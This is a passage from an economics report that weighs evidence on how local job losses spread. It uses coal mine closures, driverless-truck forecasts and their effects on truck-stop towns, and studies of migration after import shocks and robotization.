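Becker (2026) compares two German coal industries and expects larger spillovers from hard coal, which had close ties to other local producers, than from lignite, which was more isolated. If that is right, a forecaster needs to know what the neighboring factories make and whom they buy from, and a national average multiplier won't help much.

### A larger area, a larger count

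The fracking boom that hurt coal also provides evidence on how far job gains spread. In *Geographic Dispersion of Economic Shocks*, Feyrer, Mansur and Sacerdote (2017) estimated that $1 million of new oil and gas production added $80,000 in wages within the county and $257,000 within 100 miles. A 2015 version of the paper put the corresponding job gains at 0.78 in the county and 2.49 within 100 miles.

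These counts include the drilling workers, so they are not additional jobs per direct job, but they show how the choice of area can distort a multiplier. An analyst who divided all the jobs within 100 miles by the direct jobs in one county could get a ratio three times as high as for the county alone.

The study may overstate this growth. Counties with oil and gas tend to be near one another, so a county's growth may come partly from its neighbors' wells. James and Smith (2020), in a comment on the study, accounted for this and found that the effects spread less. Feyrer and colleagues (2020) replied that similar controls did not significantly change their results, and that James and Smith's method underestimates the spread when population is unevenly distributed.

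The coal studies found that effects spread less to neighboring counties. Nason and colleagues found no effect on jobs, wages or output in neighboring coal counties without net closures. Kraynak found a small and statistically insignificant effect on total employment in neighboring counties without mines. One reason may be that drilling crews and their suppliers travel from site to site, while a mine stays in one place. But neither study tested for effects as far as 100 miles away, so both could have missed business lost by distant suppliers.

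### Mines that closed and mines that mechanized

The losses of the 2010s came from closures and lower production, not from labor-saving machines. Jackson, Bowen and colleagues reported that Appalachian coal production fell faster than employment between 2005 and 2015, the reverse of what mechanization does. In the counties that lost mines, output fell by 14 percent and employment by 4 percent. These studies therefore measure what happens when the region ships less coal, which takes business from railroads and equipment suppliers as well as work from miners.

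Black and colleagues name mining technology as one cause of the 1980s coal bust, noting that mines introduced automated methods and hired better-educated workers during the decade. They do not separate the jobs lost to machines from those lost to cheap oil and western coal, so their estimates of 0.35 and 1.10 cover both.

An earlier period is a closer parallel to automation. In 1950 the United Mine Workers agreed to let coal companies use more machines underground, accepting far fewer jobs in exchange for better pay and conditions for the miners who remained, according to the West Virginia Encyclopedia's *Coal Mine Mechanization*. Many of those who lost their jobs left for Ohio and northern cities. The population and economy of McDowell County shrank drastically between 1950 and 1970. Myers, in *Coal Mechanization and Migration from McDowell County, West Virginia, 1932-1970*, attributes the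 loss of jobs to the industry's growing use of continuous mining machines, which cut and loaded coal in one step.

McDowell's history shows that a mining county can decline severely after its mines mechanize. It doesn't provide a job multiplier, because Myers did not compare McDowell with similar counties whose mines did not mechanize, and demand for coal was changing at the same time.

The 1950 deal also shows how automation can leave more money in a region than a mine closure does. Suppose machines replace 400 of a county's 1,000 miners and the other 600 get a 20 percent raise. The raises equal 120 of the 400 lost paychecks, so total pay falls by 28 percent instead of 40, and local shops lose less business. If the 400 had lost their jobs because a mine closed, the remaining miners would probably not have gotten raises.

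Researchers have so far projected the effects of newer machines more than they have measured them. *Automation at mines will have significant impact on jobs, tax revenues*, from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, describes a study that used mining companies' purchasing records to estimate the effects of technologies such as self-driving trucks. The projected effects include losses of local jobs and other benefits for mining regions and countries.

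A forecaster applying the coal results to automation should leave out most of the losses in transportation and utilities, since a mechanized mine still ships its coal. Those industries account for most of the additional jobs lost in Kraynak's study. The remaining losses come mainly from reduced spending, and there is conflicting evidence about them. Kraynak found no clear effect on local services, while Black and colleagues found that each mining job lost in the 1980s eliminated about one job in construction, retail and services within five years. Kraynak's result is probably the better guide for a region where displaced workers can find other jobs nearby, and Black and colleagues' result for an isolated region that many of them leave.

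## Driverless trucks: lost driving work, roadside towns and cheaper freight

Trucking companies, like mines, can automate without cutting output. Forecasts of how driverless trucks would affect US employment range from a loss of almost 1.8 million jobs to a small net increase. The difference depends mostly on which driving jobs the forecasters counted and whether they included the gains from cheaper freight.

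### How many driving jobs are at risk

Groshen, Helper and colleagues (2018) made one of the broadest counts in *Preparing U.S. Workers and Employers for an Autonomous Vehicle Future*. For each occupation that involves driving, they estimated the share of jobs that full automation would eliminate and multiplied it by employment in 2016. In their faster trucking scenario, automation eliminates 65 percent of the 1.53 million jobs driving heavy trucks and 55 percent of the 781,000 jobs driving delivery vans and other light trucks. Including bus drivers brings the loss to 1.59 million driving jobs. Other occupations bring the total to almost 1.8 million, according to Taylor and Waschik.

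The labor economists Maury Gittleman and Kristen Monaco reached a much lower figure of at most about 400,000 jobs. They point out that federal statistics group different kinds of truck driver together, and that many drivers also inspect loads, secure cargo and do other work that a self-driving system doesn't take over. Long-haul drivers have fewer of these duties and spend most of their time on highways, which are simpler to navigate than city streets. Viscelli's *Driverless?* (2018) also considers long-haul jobs the most vulnerable and counts 294,000 of them. About 211,000 are in a part of the industry with difficult working conditions and high turnover.

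Taylor and Waschik start from an estimate of 539,000 long-haul drivers in 2018. No federal statistic counts these drivers directly, so they use a 2002 survey of trucks to estimate that about 52 percent of tractor-trailer drivers at for-hire trucking companies work long-haul, meaning more than 200 miles, compared with only 8 percent at firms that carry their own goods. They assume that automation could replace 80 percent of these long-haul drivers, or about 431,000.

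| Forecast | Driving jobs eliminated | Which drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Groshen and colleagues, full automation | 1.59 million | Heavy trucks, light trucks and buses |
| Taylor and Waschik, at 2018 employment | 431,000 | Long-haul |
| Gittleman and Monaco | At most about 400,000 | Long-haul |
| Viscelli | 294,000 | Long-haul |
| Groshen and colleagues, driverless on some routes only | About 160,000 | Heavy trucks, light trucks and buses |

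The last row reverses the order. Groshen and colleagues assume that trucks able to drive themselves only on certain stretches of road would eliminate a tenth as many jobs as full automation. The long-haul forecasts are about this more limited technology, and they expect it to eliminate two or three times as many jobs as Groshen and colleagues do. The forecast with the widest count is therefore fairly cautious about the next stage of the technology.

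Groshen and colleagues also count job losses among some people who don't drive for a living. They expect driverless trucks to eliminate 5 percent of police patrol jobs and 2.4 percent of security guard jobs, and they also list car mechanics and parking attendants as affected. Their list leaves out truck-stop cashiers, motel clerks and cooks. They treat any unlisted occupation that involves no driving, such as teaching, as unaffected.

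The study's total is a gross count of the jobs that driverless vehicles would directly make unnecessary. It leaves out the jobs that would disappear when drivers spend less, an omission the study calls "a clear source of underestimation". The study also gives no number for the jobs that driverless vehicles would create.

### Jobs at truck stops

Santens's argument about truck-stop towns applies to places such as Ogallala, Nebraska, on Interstate 80, where businesses sell fuel, food and rooms to people passing through. Restaurants usually count as local services, but a truck-stop restaurant brings in money from outside, much as a factory does. If the restaurant's customers disappear, the town loses part of its tradable sector.

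Federal rules require truck drivers to rest for ten hours after at most eleven hours of driving. A driverless truck still needs fuel and maintenance, but it has no driver who needs dinner, a shower or a place to park overnight.

About 70,000 people worked at US truck stops in the early 2020s, or 0.13 for each of the 539,000 long-haul drivers. This ratio is too high as an estimate of truck-stop jobs lost per driver, because truck stops also serve motorists and short-haul drivers, and driverless trucks would still need workers to fuel them. But it leaves out jobs at motels and independent restaurants. It happens to match the earlier freight example, in which each driver's $8,000 a year in spending on meals and hotels supported about 0.13 jobs, including jobs at suppliers.

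Even if every truck stop closed, far fewer jobs would be lost there nationally than in driving, but the local effect could be severe. Suppose a town has 2,500 jobs, of which 200 depend on truckers. If all 200 disappear, and every two lost jobs lead to the loss of one more local job, the town loses 300 jobs, or 12 percent of its employment. If 35 towns each lost this many jobs, the total would be 10,500, which would hardly change national employment figures.

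New jobs may appear elsewhere. Many developers plan to use driverless trucks only on highways, with human drivers taking the trailers through cities at each end. Workers at the transfer hubs would switch trailers, inspect trucks and clean sensors. But a hub has to be near the city it serves, so one outside Denver would do little for motel staff in Ogallala, more than 200 miles away.

When truck drivers lose their jobs, their households also spend less, usually in a different town from the ones where the drivers stopped on the road. A driver from Ohio who eats in Ogallala, Nebraska, still pays rent and buys groceries in Ohio. Forecasters can use an ordinary local multiplier to estimate the loss in the home town, but it is little help for towns along the route, because drivers spend money there without living or working there.

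### Towns that lost their through traffic

The sociologist W. Fred Cottrell described an earlier case in *Death by Dieselization* (1951). A railroad had built up a desert town, which Cottrell called Caliente, to service steam locomotives, which had to stop regularly for water, fuel and repairs. Diesel locomotives could travel much farther between stops, so when the railroad switched to them, it no longer needed most of the work done in Caliente.

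What happened in Caliente resembles driverless trucking more closely than a mine closure does. The trains kept running and transport became cheaper, but the benefits went to the railroad and its customers across the country. People who had invested the most in the town, such as homeowners and shopkeepers, lost the most, while those who rented rooms could leave with much smaller losses.

Cottrell's study shows how a town can lose its purpose, but not how often this happens. It covers a single town, chosen because the damage was severe, and has no comparison group.

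Highway bypasses provide more cases, because a new road around a town takes through traffic off the main street within days. *The Economic Impacts of Highway Bypasses on Communities*, a 1998 study by the Wisconsin Department of Transportation, found little harm to the overall economy of most bypassed towns, though the smallest were at greater risk. Srinivasan and Kockelman (2002) compared small and medium-sized Texas towns with and without a bypass and found that sales per resident fell in the bypassed towns, most sharply at gas stations.

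These results suggest that a town with other employers can usually cope with losing through traffic. They may understate the danger to a truck-stop town, because a bypass leaves the customers only a few miles away. A restaurant owner can reopen at the interchange after a bypass, but moving would not bring back truckers replaced by driverless trucks. However, a bypass also diverts cars, while driverless trucks would not take away the motorists, so a town that serves mainly vacationers has less to fear than one that serves mainly truckers.

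### Adding the gains from cheaper freight

Taylor and Waschik wanted to include the whole economy. They used USAGE-Hwy, a general-equilibrium model that Victoria University in Australia developed from an earlier model of the US economy. Unlike an input-output table, it lets prices and wages change. They first ran it to 2050 without driverless trucks, then ran it again with these changes to long-haul trucking:

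| Change | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Drivers | Automation replaces up to 80 percent of them |
| Purchase price | $100,000 more per truck at first, falling to $50,000 |
| Capital | 45 percent less for the same amount of freight, since trucks can run almost nonstop |
| Fuel | 5.22 percent less |
| Crashes | At 2018 traffic levels, up to 161 fewer deaths and $97 million less in medical costs a year |

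The speed of adoption is uncertain, so the study uses three scenarios. Ten years after the technology arrives, about 95 percent of trucking firms have started buying driverless trucks in the fast scenario, 60 percent in the medium one and 30 percent in the slow one. Long-haul trucks last about nine years, so a firm that has started replaces a ninth of its fleet each year.

In the fast scenario, the industry has converted 48 percent of its long-haul fleet by 2030. Tractor-trailer drivers earn about 59 percent of the payroll at for-hire trucking companies, and about 52 percent of those drivers work long-haul. Multiplied together, these three shares imply that for-hire companies need roughly 15 percent less labor to move the same freight. For firms that carry their own goods, the labor saving is only 2.3 percent, because few of their drivers work long-haul.

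Automation makes trucking cheaper, so customers use more of it. For-hire trucking output is about 8 percent higher in 2050 than it would have been without automation. Some of this business comes from railroads, whose output is about 10 percent lower. Most other industries grow slightly because they pay less for transport. Total US output is between 0.35 and 0.40 percent higher, or as much as $84 billion a year in an economy the size of 2018's.

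Employment is also higher, by an average of 36,000 to 48,000 jobs over the period. Cheaper freight and the purchase of new trucks increase investment. More equipment per worker raises productivity across the economy, so firms want to hire more workers at the current wage. Wages in the model adjust slowly, and employment stays above its normal level until they catch up.

Some of the inputs seem to overstate the savings. The 45 percent capital saving comes from McKinsey's estimate of how much full autonomy could cut a truck's total cost of ownership. That term usually covers more than the truck itself, often including fuel and the driver's pay, which the model already reduces separately. If McKinsey used it in that sense, Taylor and Waschik counted part of the saving twice. They also did not reduce the labor saving to account for people who might supervise the trucks remotely.

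Trucking deregulation provides partial historical evidence of the effects of cheaper freight. The Motor Carrier Act of 1980 made it much easier for new companies to enter the industry and compete on price. Freight became cheaper and trucking employment grew, but drivers lost bargaining power. In 1987, the economist Nancy Rose estimated that unionized truckers' wage advantage over nonunion truckers had fallen from about 50 percent to less than 30 percent.

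The evidence from the 1980s supports the assumption that lower rates attract more freight. It is weak evidence that extra freight would create driving jobs after automation, because every additional truck in the 1980s needed a driver. It also shows that freight customers can gain while drivers earn less, even when the number of jobs rises.

### Three versions of the same model

Waschik, Taylor and colleagues (2021) first published results from this model in *Macroeconomic Impacts of Automated Driving Systems in Long-Haul Trucking*, which they produced for the US Department of Transportation. Later that year, Waschik (2021) published a version with results for California, *Evaluating the impact of autonomous long-haul trucking deployment in California using USAGE-Hwy*.

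| Result for the whole country | Waschik and colleagues, January 2021 | Waschik, December 2021 | Taylor and Waschik, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of the economic data | 2016 | 2018 | 2018 |
| Gain in total output after 30 years, fast scenario | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.40% |
| Gain in for-hire trucking output | About 4% | About 4% | About 8% |
| Average gain in jobs, slow to fast | 26,400–35,100 | 15,200–23,700 | 35,800–48,300 |
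| Most layoffs of long-haul drivers in one year | 11,300 | 11,600 | Almost 10,000 |

The versions agree closely on layoffs and total output, but the job gain in the last version is about twice that in the second. They use economic data from the same year and assume almost identical savings, but one difference is how much capital the model assigns to trucking. By 2050, capital in for-hire trucking accounts for 0.09 percent of the national economy in the California version and 0.29 percent in the 2022 version, so saving 45 percent of it is worth more in the 2022 version. This probably explains part of the gap. Either gain is tiny compared with total US employment, and the estimate could easily have been half or twice as large.

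### Why the model finds a job gain

The number of jobs gained depends more on how the model handles labor supply than on driverless trucks. The model fixes labor supply in advance, based on population and the share of people who want to work. If firms want more workers than there are, wages rise until the extra demand disappears. In the fast scenario, employment peaks in 2034 at almost 0.06 percent above its normal level and has nearly returned to normal by 2050.

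The model therefore can't produce a lasting fall in employment, however many drivers the trucks replace. It doesn't allow for drivers giving up looking for work, which would reduce the labor supply. Research on coal mines and Chinese imports found that many people in affected regions stopped working. Groshen and colleagues expect a modest effect of this kind, estimating that vehicle automation could lower labor force participation by about 0.1 percentage points at its worst in the 2040s.

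The model assumes that all displaced workers eventually find other jobs, so by 2050 its total employment is close to what it would have been without automation. That is a gain of about one other job for each driving job lost. The Economic Policy Institute's table gives a *loss* of 1.08 supplier jobs for each direct trucking job lost, but it applies to a trucking company that closes and assumes that displaced workers find no other work. Neither number measures what would happen to displaced drivers.

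### Why it finds so few layoffs

Taylor and Waschik conclude that layoffs "should not be a significant concern". In the slow and medium scenarios, nobody is laid off. In the fast scenario, layoffs last five years, starting in 2032, and reach almost 10,000 in the worst year, about 1.4 percent of the long-haul jobs that would have existed without automation.

These low figures are compatible with a very large loss of driving work. The model assumes that long-haul driving would otherwise grow with truck traffic, by about 75 percent between 2018 and 2050. At that rate, the country would need roughly 945,000 long-haul drivers in 2050. Replacing 80 percent of them would leave about 189,000, which is about 750,000 fewer than without automation and about 370,000 fewer than in 2020.

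Most of these jobs disappear without a layoff because drivers leave and nobody replaces them. Taylor and Waschik define yearly hiring as

new hiring = drivers this year − drivers last year + 10.5% × drivers last year

The last term is the number of drivers who retire or change occupations. If the industry needs 8 percent fewer drivers than last year, it still hires a few, because 10.5 percent have left. Layoffs begin only when the number of drivers needed falls by more than 10.5 percent in a single year.

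Projected layoffs therefore depend more on the turnover rate than on economic or traffic growth. When Waschik and colleagues halved economic growth and the growth in truck traffic, layoffs in the worst year rose only from 11,300 to 12,300. In the fast scenario, about 300,000 long-haul drivers remain at the end of 2031, and about 32,000 of them leave through normal turnover over the next year. If only half as many left, layoffs in the worst year would be more than 20,000 instead of 10,000.

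Turnover could rise if some drivers saw no future in the job and left early, or fall if automation also reduced hiring in the jobs other drivers would have moved to. The model covers only trucking, so it leaves out the second possibility.

Restaurants in truck-stop towns lose customers when driverless trucks replace trucks with drivers, whether those drivers retired or were laid off. When retiring drivers are not replaced, there are also fewer openings for new ones. In the model, trucking firms would hire about 111,000 new long-haul drivers in 2050 without automation, but only about 20,000 with it. Layoff counts don't include the people who would have become truck drivers and have to find other work.

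### Can long-haul drivers switch to short routes?

Taylor and Waschik also expect any laid-off long-haul drivers to find work on shorter routes. There were about 1.3 million other tractor-trailer drivers in 2018. At the same 10.5 percent turnover, roughly 138,000 of them leave each year, more than ten times the largest number of layoffs in any year.

There seem to be enough openings for the laid-off drivers, but most of these openings exist because somebody left, and without automation another applicant would have filled them. Taking one of these jobs protects a long-haul driver's income, but it doesn't add a job, and the other applicant has to look elsewhere.

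Switching to local delivery may not fully protect a long-haul driver's income. According to *Driverless?*, local delivery drivers earn the lowest wages in the industry, less than the long-haul drivers most at risk. Many long-haul drivers can live in rural areas because they spend most nights away from home, but short routes tend to start and end in cities, so drivers in small towns may have to move if they switch.

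Transfer hubs would create some new local driving, which none of the three versions includes. Waschik and colleagues left it out because they lacked data, and they note that this may overstate layoffs. The new work would probably be modest. Suppose a long trip takes 20 hours of driving, 18 on highways and two in cities. Ten trips need 200 hours of human driving today and would need 20 with highway automation. Even if cheaper freight increased the number of trips by half, people would drive only 30 hours, 170 fewer than today.

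The new short-route work would last only while city driving remained hard to automate. In Groshen and colleagues' full-automation scenario, 55 percent of light delivery jobs are lost, along with most heavy trucking jobs. Displaced long-haul drivers would then compete for short routes as those jobs disappeared too.

### National gains and local losses

Of the three, only the California version gives results for a smaller area. Its regional module divides the national result for each industry among the states. A state does better than average if it has many jobs in industries that gain from cheaper freight, or if it sells a lot to states that do. The module then adds local multiplier effects, so shops do better in states whose other industries are growing.

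In the fast scenario, California gains 2,394 jobs, an increase of 0.010 percent compared with 0.023 percent nationally. A small gain is expected because the method starts from a small national gain and divides it up by industry. The method could show a loss in a state with many jobs in shrinking industries, such as railroads, but not in a town whose restaurants depend on truckers, because the model treats all restaurants in a state as one industry, wherever they are.

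Taylor and Waschik estimate that output at American restaurants and bars in the 2040s will be about 0.5 percent higher than it would be without automation, because households will have more money to spend. This national average could include large losses along interstate highways and slightly better business everywhere else.

Railroad towns could also lose jobs, though this is less obvious. A 10 percent loss of rail business would affect workers who have nothing to do with driving, in places that do not depend on truck stops. Groshen and colleagues' list of occupations omits these workers too, because they would lose work to cheaper trucking rather than be replaced by a vehicle. The size of this loss is uncertain. It doubles or halves depending on how willing shippers are assumed to be to switch from rail to road, and trucking output grows only half as much in the first version of the model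 as in the last.

In summarizing the California results, Waschik also claims that the slow and medium scenarios would "preserve" long-haul trucking jobs. In the model, those scenarios avoid layoffs, but employment at for-hire trucking companies is still 18 to 20 percent lower by 2050 than it would otherwise have been.

How the gains and losses are spread matters as much as their totals. Waschik and colleagues put the average benefit at $35 to $69 per US resident per year, including the value of fewer road deaths. Groshen and colleagues estimate that each worker laid off because of driverless vehicles would lose about $80,000 over a lifetime. The two studies cover different vehicles, so one figure can't be subtracted from the other. Still, they show how a policy could benefit almost everyone slightly while costing a driver or the owner of a roadside diner several years' savings. The gains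 may well be large enough to compensate these people, but the model includes no mechanism for doing so.

### Driverless freight in late 2026

In 2019, the US Government Accountability Office reported in *Automated Trucking* that people in the industry thought widespread use of automated trucks was years or decades away. Since then, a few companies have removed the driver on selected routes, and *Macroeconomic Impacts of Automated Long-Haul Trucking* (2025), a presentation on the Transportation Department model, lists the main steps. Gatik began running a 7.4-mile route for Walmart in Arkansas in 2021. Kodiak's trucks delivered sand for fracking on private roads in Texas in late 2024, and Aurora began driverless trips between Dallas and Houston in May 2025.

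Michigan Public's *Will technology provide a boost to truck drivers* (2025) describes Texas as a center for tests by Aurora, Waabi and Kodiak because of its long highways and friendly regulations. Aurora is working with truck makers to build its system into new vehicles. In SAN's *The road to autonomous tractor-trailers is full of obstacles*, an expert at a freight research group describes early runs in Texas with a safety driver or other close monitoring.

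Driverless trucks probably still carry a very small share of US freight in late 2026. Heavy Duty Trucking, a trade publication, quotes an industry forecast of 100,000 to 200,000 self-driving vehicles within two years. Even if all 200,000 were trucks, they would make up less than 2 percent of the roughly 12 million trucks in the country.

People may also remain more involved than the model assumes. For *Autonomous Trucking*, D'Agostino and Fuller (2026) reviewed research and interviewed experts about driverless trucks, trucks that travel in linked convoys, and systems that assist a driver. They expect people to keep working alongside the technology in all three. With driverless trucks, some of the savings on drivers would therefore go to pay other workers.

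The model's timetable is already out of date. Taylor and Waschik assumed that firms would start buying driverless trucks in 2021, and in the fast scenario almost half of the long-haul fleet is converted by 2030. If adoption is dated from the start of Aurora's Dallas–Houston service instead, the five years of layoffs move from 2032–2036 to about 2036–2040. The change could then be faster than they assumed, because equipment has become cheaper. According to the 2025 presentation, a passenger-car system of lidar, the laser sensors that many self-driving vehicles use, cost $75,000 in 2015 and as little as $500 in 2025.

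The first driverless routes are too short to show much about the effect on roadside towns. Dallas and Houston are only about 240 miles apart, so a human driver can make the trip in an afternoon without stopping overnight. Losses at motels and truck stops would become visible only when driverless trucks took over trips of a day or more, such as those along Interstate 80.

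## Who moves, who stays and how long the losses last

When a mine closes or truckers stop coming through a town, some of the people who lose their jobs move away to look for work and others stay. Their decisions affect how many more local jobs disappear. Those decisions also affect which statistics show the losses, because people who leave no longer count in the region's unemployment rate.

### How departures hide a job loss

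Suppose a region has 20,000 working-age adults, of whom 15,200 have jobs and 800 are looking for one. The unemployment rate is 5 percent, because it is based only on the 16,000 people who are working or looking for work. Employers then cut 1,000 jobs.

In the earlier household example, each lost job eliminated 0.5 local service jobs if the household lost its whole income, and about 0.3 if benefits replaced a third of everyone's lost income. After 1,000 layoffs, the region therefore loses about 300 more jobs if the laid-off workers stay and receive benefits, or 500 if they move away and spend all their money elsewhere.

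| What people do after losing a job | Total jobs lost | Unemployment rate | Working-age adults with a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the layoffs | 0 | 5.0% | 76.0% |
| All stay and look for work | 1,300 | 13.1% | 69.5% |
| All stay but stop looking | 1,300 | 5.4% | 69.5% |
| All leave | 1,500 | 5.5% | 74.1% |

The region loses the most jobs when all 1,500 people leave, yet its unemployment rate hardly rises and its employment rate falls by only two points. The unemployment rate alone can't distinguish this outcome from the one in which 1,300 people stay and stop looking for work. That is one reason to count jobs as well, as did the study of Appalachian mine closures, which followed losses for ten years. But none of these figures shows whether the people who left have found work.

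### The older view: workers leave and balance returns

For a long time, many economists thought that workers moving away would undo most of the damage from regional job losses. In *Regional Evolutions*, Blanchard and Katz (1992) studied employment in US states over the previous 40 years and found that a state that lost jobs usually returned to normal unemployment within about a decade, mainly because workers left rather than because employers hired again. A region can therefore lose jobs permanently without a lasting rise in unemployment.

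Poorer parts of the country also gradually caught up with richer ones between 1880 and 1980, as Russ and Shambaugh note in a paper for the Boston Fed. That convergence later slowed or stopped.

### Places that recovered and workers who did not

*Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) examines what happened in the regions that faced the most Chinese import competition. It links payroll records from 43 states to census and tax data to follow individual workers from 2000 to 2019. Most earlier studies compared snapshots of each region, so they couldn't show whether a region's workers were the same people at the end of the period as at the start.

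The table shows their estimates for a commuting zone whose exposure to Chinese imports was one standard deviation above average. In a bell-shaped distribution, that would be higher than about 84 percent of zones. All changes are relative to a zone with average exposure.

| Change since 2000 | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs, per 100 working-age adults in 2000 | −0.8 | −1.4 |
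| Other jobs, per 100 working-age adults in 2000 | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs, per 100 working-age adults in 2000 | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Share of current working-age adults with a job | −1.4 points | −1.0 points |

The number of jobs more than recovered, but the employment rate did not recover because the population grew faster than employment. Suppose a zone had 10,000 working-age adults in 2000, 7,500 of them with jobs. If it gains 210 jobs and 430 adults, its employment rate falls from 75 to 73.9 percent.

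The choice of denominator probably also explains much of the conflict with the 2021 paper by Autor, Dorn and Hanson, which found that other industries had replaced only about 14 percent of the lost factory jobs by 2019. That paper divided employment by each zone's current population, while the newer one divides it by the zone's population in 2000.

Few of the new jobs went to former factory workers. Autor and colleagues divided the net gain of 2.1 jobs by where the workers came from:

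| Source of the change by 2019 | Jobs per 100 working-age adults in 2000 |
|---|---|
| Young people who were under 18 in 2000 | +1.7 |
| Adults with no recorded job in 2000, including new immigrants | +1.0 |
| Fewer workers leaving for jobs in other zones | +0.3 |
| More workers dropping out of employment | −0.4 |
| Fewer workers arriving from other zones | −0.6 |

The remaining 0.1 comes from workers who aged past 64. Contrary to what the older view predicted about migration, workers in the exposed zones became less likely to take a job elsewhere, and outside workers became less likely to move in.

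More than half of the new jobs outside manufacturing were in health care and education, and most of the rest were in shops, restaurants and hotels. Women accounted for almost three quarters of the net gain in employment, and college graduates for more than 95 percent. US-born Hispanics and immigrants also gained many jobs. White and Black Americans without a college degree bore almost all the net losses. Nearly two thirds of the net gain was in jobs with pay in the bottom third of US earnings in 2000, adjusted for inflation.

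Among people who had worked in manufacturing in 2000, the employment rate ten years later was about one percentage point lower in the more exposed zone. By 2019 most of that gap had closed, but many had moved into industries that paid less. Those who had started in the bottom or middle third of earners were also less likely to have reached the top third. This was partly true even of middle earners who kept a factory job in the same zone.

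More than half of the decline in manufacturing employment came from young people not entering factory work when they otherwise would have, rather than from layoffs. The driverless-truck forecasts showed a similar pattern.

### Did imports really cause the recovery?

The growth outside manufacturing is surprisingly large. Exposed zones gained 3.5 non-manufacturing jobs for every 1.4 manufacturing jobs they lost. If imports caused both changes, each lost factory job led to 2.5 new jobs elsewhere in the local economy, which is hard to explain.

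Autor and colleagues call their results something of a paradox, and suggest that older workers who stay may be part of the explanation. When these workers retire, Social Security and Medicare bring federal money into the region, which pays for doctors, nurses and care workers. A clinic that treats Medicare patients brings in outside income much as the factory once did. Younger people move in to do the work, and their children need teachers. This explanation is consistent with which industries grew, but the researchers did not test it.

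Some exposed zones might also have grown anyway. The researchers found no sign that these zones had unusually many children in 2000, and the young workers began to appear only around 2010. But exposure was associated with about 5 percent more growth in the working-age population before controlling for earlier population patterns and only 3 percent more afterward, which suggests that some of the growth had other causes. The estimate for the employment rate in 2019 is also too imprecise to rule out a full recovery.

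The evidence that the original workers had worse careers seems stronger than the evidence that imports eventually added jobs. A forecaster shouldn't use the 2019 figures to offset each job lost to automation with 2.5 new local jobs.

It is also unclear why so few people left. They may have lacked the money to move or wanted to stay near family. Cheaper housing and government benefits made staying easier. The regions they might have moved to may also have been losing factory jobs. If that last explanation is right, workers should leave more readily when only a few regions are losing jobs.

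### Graduates leave coal country

Coal counties lost people as well as jobs. Krause studied 413 Appalachian counties and estimated the effects of the fall in coal employment between 2007 and 2017. For each coal job lost per 100 working-age adults, total employment fell by 3.2 percent and the working-age population by 1.4 percent. The region's coal counties had about 63 jobs per 100 working-age adults in 2007, so a 3.2 percent fall is about two jobs, the coal job itself and roughly one other.

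The population loss varied by education. The number of men with a college degree fell by 3.1 percent, while there was no clear change among men who hadn't finished high school. People kept leaving long after the layoffs of the 1980s bust. An equally large loss of coal jobs in that decade reduced the number of college-educated adults by 0.7 percent by 1990, 2.2 percent by 2000 and 3.2 percent by 2007.

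Krause then tested whether the earlier loss of graduates made the later bust worse. A simple comparison wouldn't answer this, because graduates leave counties that are already declining. Instead, Krause predicted each county's change in graduates during the 1980s partly from how close it was to places where jobs were growing, since educated workers find such locations more attractive. The study then compared the quarter of counties with the worst predicted changes to the rest.

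| Effect of losing one coal job per 100 working-age adults, 2007–2017 | Worst quarter for graduates in the 1980s | Other counties |
|---|---|---|
| Total employment | −4.9% | −2.2% |
| Working-age population | −2.7% | −0.7% |
| Average pay per employee | −2.9% | −1.0% |
| Income per resident | −1.6% | No clear change |

If both groups had 63 jobs per 100 adults, these employment losses imply about 2.1 additional jobs lost per coal job in the worst quarter and 0.4 in the others. Krause also found that fewer businesses later started in counties that had lost graduates, which would leave laid-off miners with fewer potential employers.

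But remoteness may be part of the reason. A county far from growing places in the 1980s may still be far from them, so a laid-off miner there has few jobs within driving distance, regardless of what happened to the graduates. Krause's results held after controlling for earlier employment changes, but that doesn't fully separate the effect of a shortage of graduates from that of a poor location.

The people who stayed did not retrain in noticeably larger numbers either. In a separate paper on areas exposed to coal's decline, Krause (2025) found no detectable change in college enrollment or completed degrees. Government benefits per person did rise, which would have replaced some of the spending that local businesses lost.

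### Robots and rural Austria

Austrian data provide direct evidence on automation, whereas imports and coal are only parallels. *Robotization, internal migration and rural decline* (Bekhtiar, 2025) counts actual moves in 158 commuting zones between 2003 and 2016, which is possible because Austrian law requires residents to register their address.

Each additional industrial robot per 1,000 workers reduced manufacturing employment by about 0.5 percent of the working-age population and increased net departures by about 1.1 percent of that population. Over the whole period, rural areas lost 3.6 percent of their working-age population to cities. Bekhtiar estimates that the loss would have been 2.7 percent without the additional robots, so robots account for roughly a quarter of it.

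People aged 15 to 34 made up 61 percent of the additional moves to cities, and children under 15 another 20 percent. People over 50 hardly responded. Unlike in Appalachia, most of the population loss was among people with little education. Bekhtiar inferred this from changes in the number of residents at each education level, because the records of moves don't include education.

The size of the migration effect is uncertain. In a simple comparison with a full set of controls, zones with more robots had no more departures than other zones. The effect appeared only when Bekhtiar used robot growth in other rich countries as an instrument, to remove the influence of local booms that lead firms to buy robots and residents to stay. When Bekhtiar measured the change in the number of working-age residents instead of departures, the loss was only about 0.3 percent per robot, compared with 0.56 percent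 in a similar US study.

These results still give a reason not to assume that workers replaced by machines will stay in the region, as many who lost jobs to Chinese imports did. Age also matters. If automation mainly affects young people looking for a first job, many may leave before they ever appear in the region's unemployment figures. Workers in their fifties will probably stay in most cases, and their pensions and benefits will keep supporting local shops.

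### Multipliers need people who can move

Migration also helps explain why the same number of new factory jobs creates more service jobs in some places than in others. A Japanese study, *Local Multipliers, Mobility, and Agglomeration Economies* (2017), found that a new job in the tradable sector adds a significant number of local service jobs where workers move easily, and none where they don't. Regions with more people moving in had larger multipliers.

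This fits Moretti and Thulin's explanation for their low Swedish estimate, which is that service employers struggle to recruit when few people move in. Fewer newcomers also means fewer customers for those employers.

A region with immobile workers can still lose service jobs when its factory cuts staff. Having more workers available won't keep a café from closing, even though a shortage can stop one from opening. The loss should be smaller than if the workers had left, because those who stay continue to spend their benefits and savings locally.

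### House prices, taxes and schools

Some losses take years to appear because they depend on changes in home values and public budgets. When people leave and fewer arrive, demand for housing falls. Kraynak found that lower demand for coal from power plants reduced in-migration, home values and public education spending in coal counties.

When house prices fall, renters and first-time buyers can live more cheaply, which gives them a reason to stay or even to move in. But a family that owes $120,000 on a house now worth $100,000 would have to find $20,000 to sell it, just when they may have lost a paycheck. Owners who feel poorer may also spend less, which could help explain why Xu and colleagues found that falling house prices made the job losses from Chinese imports much larger.

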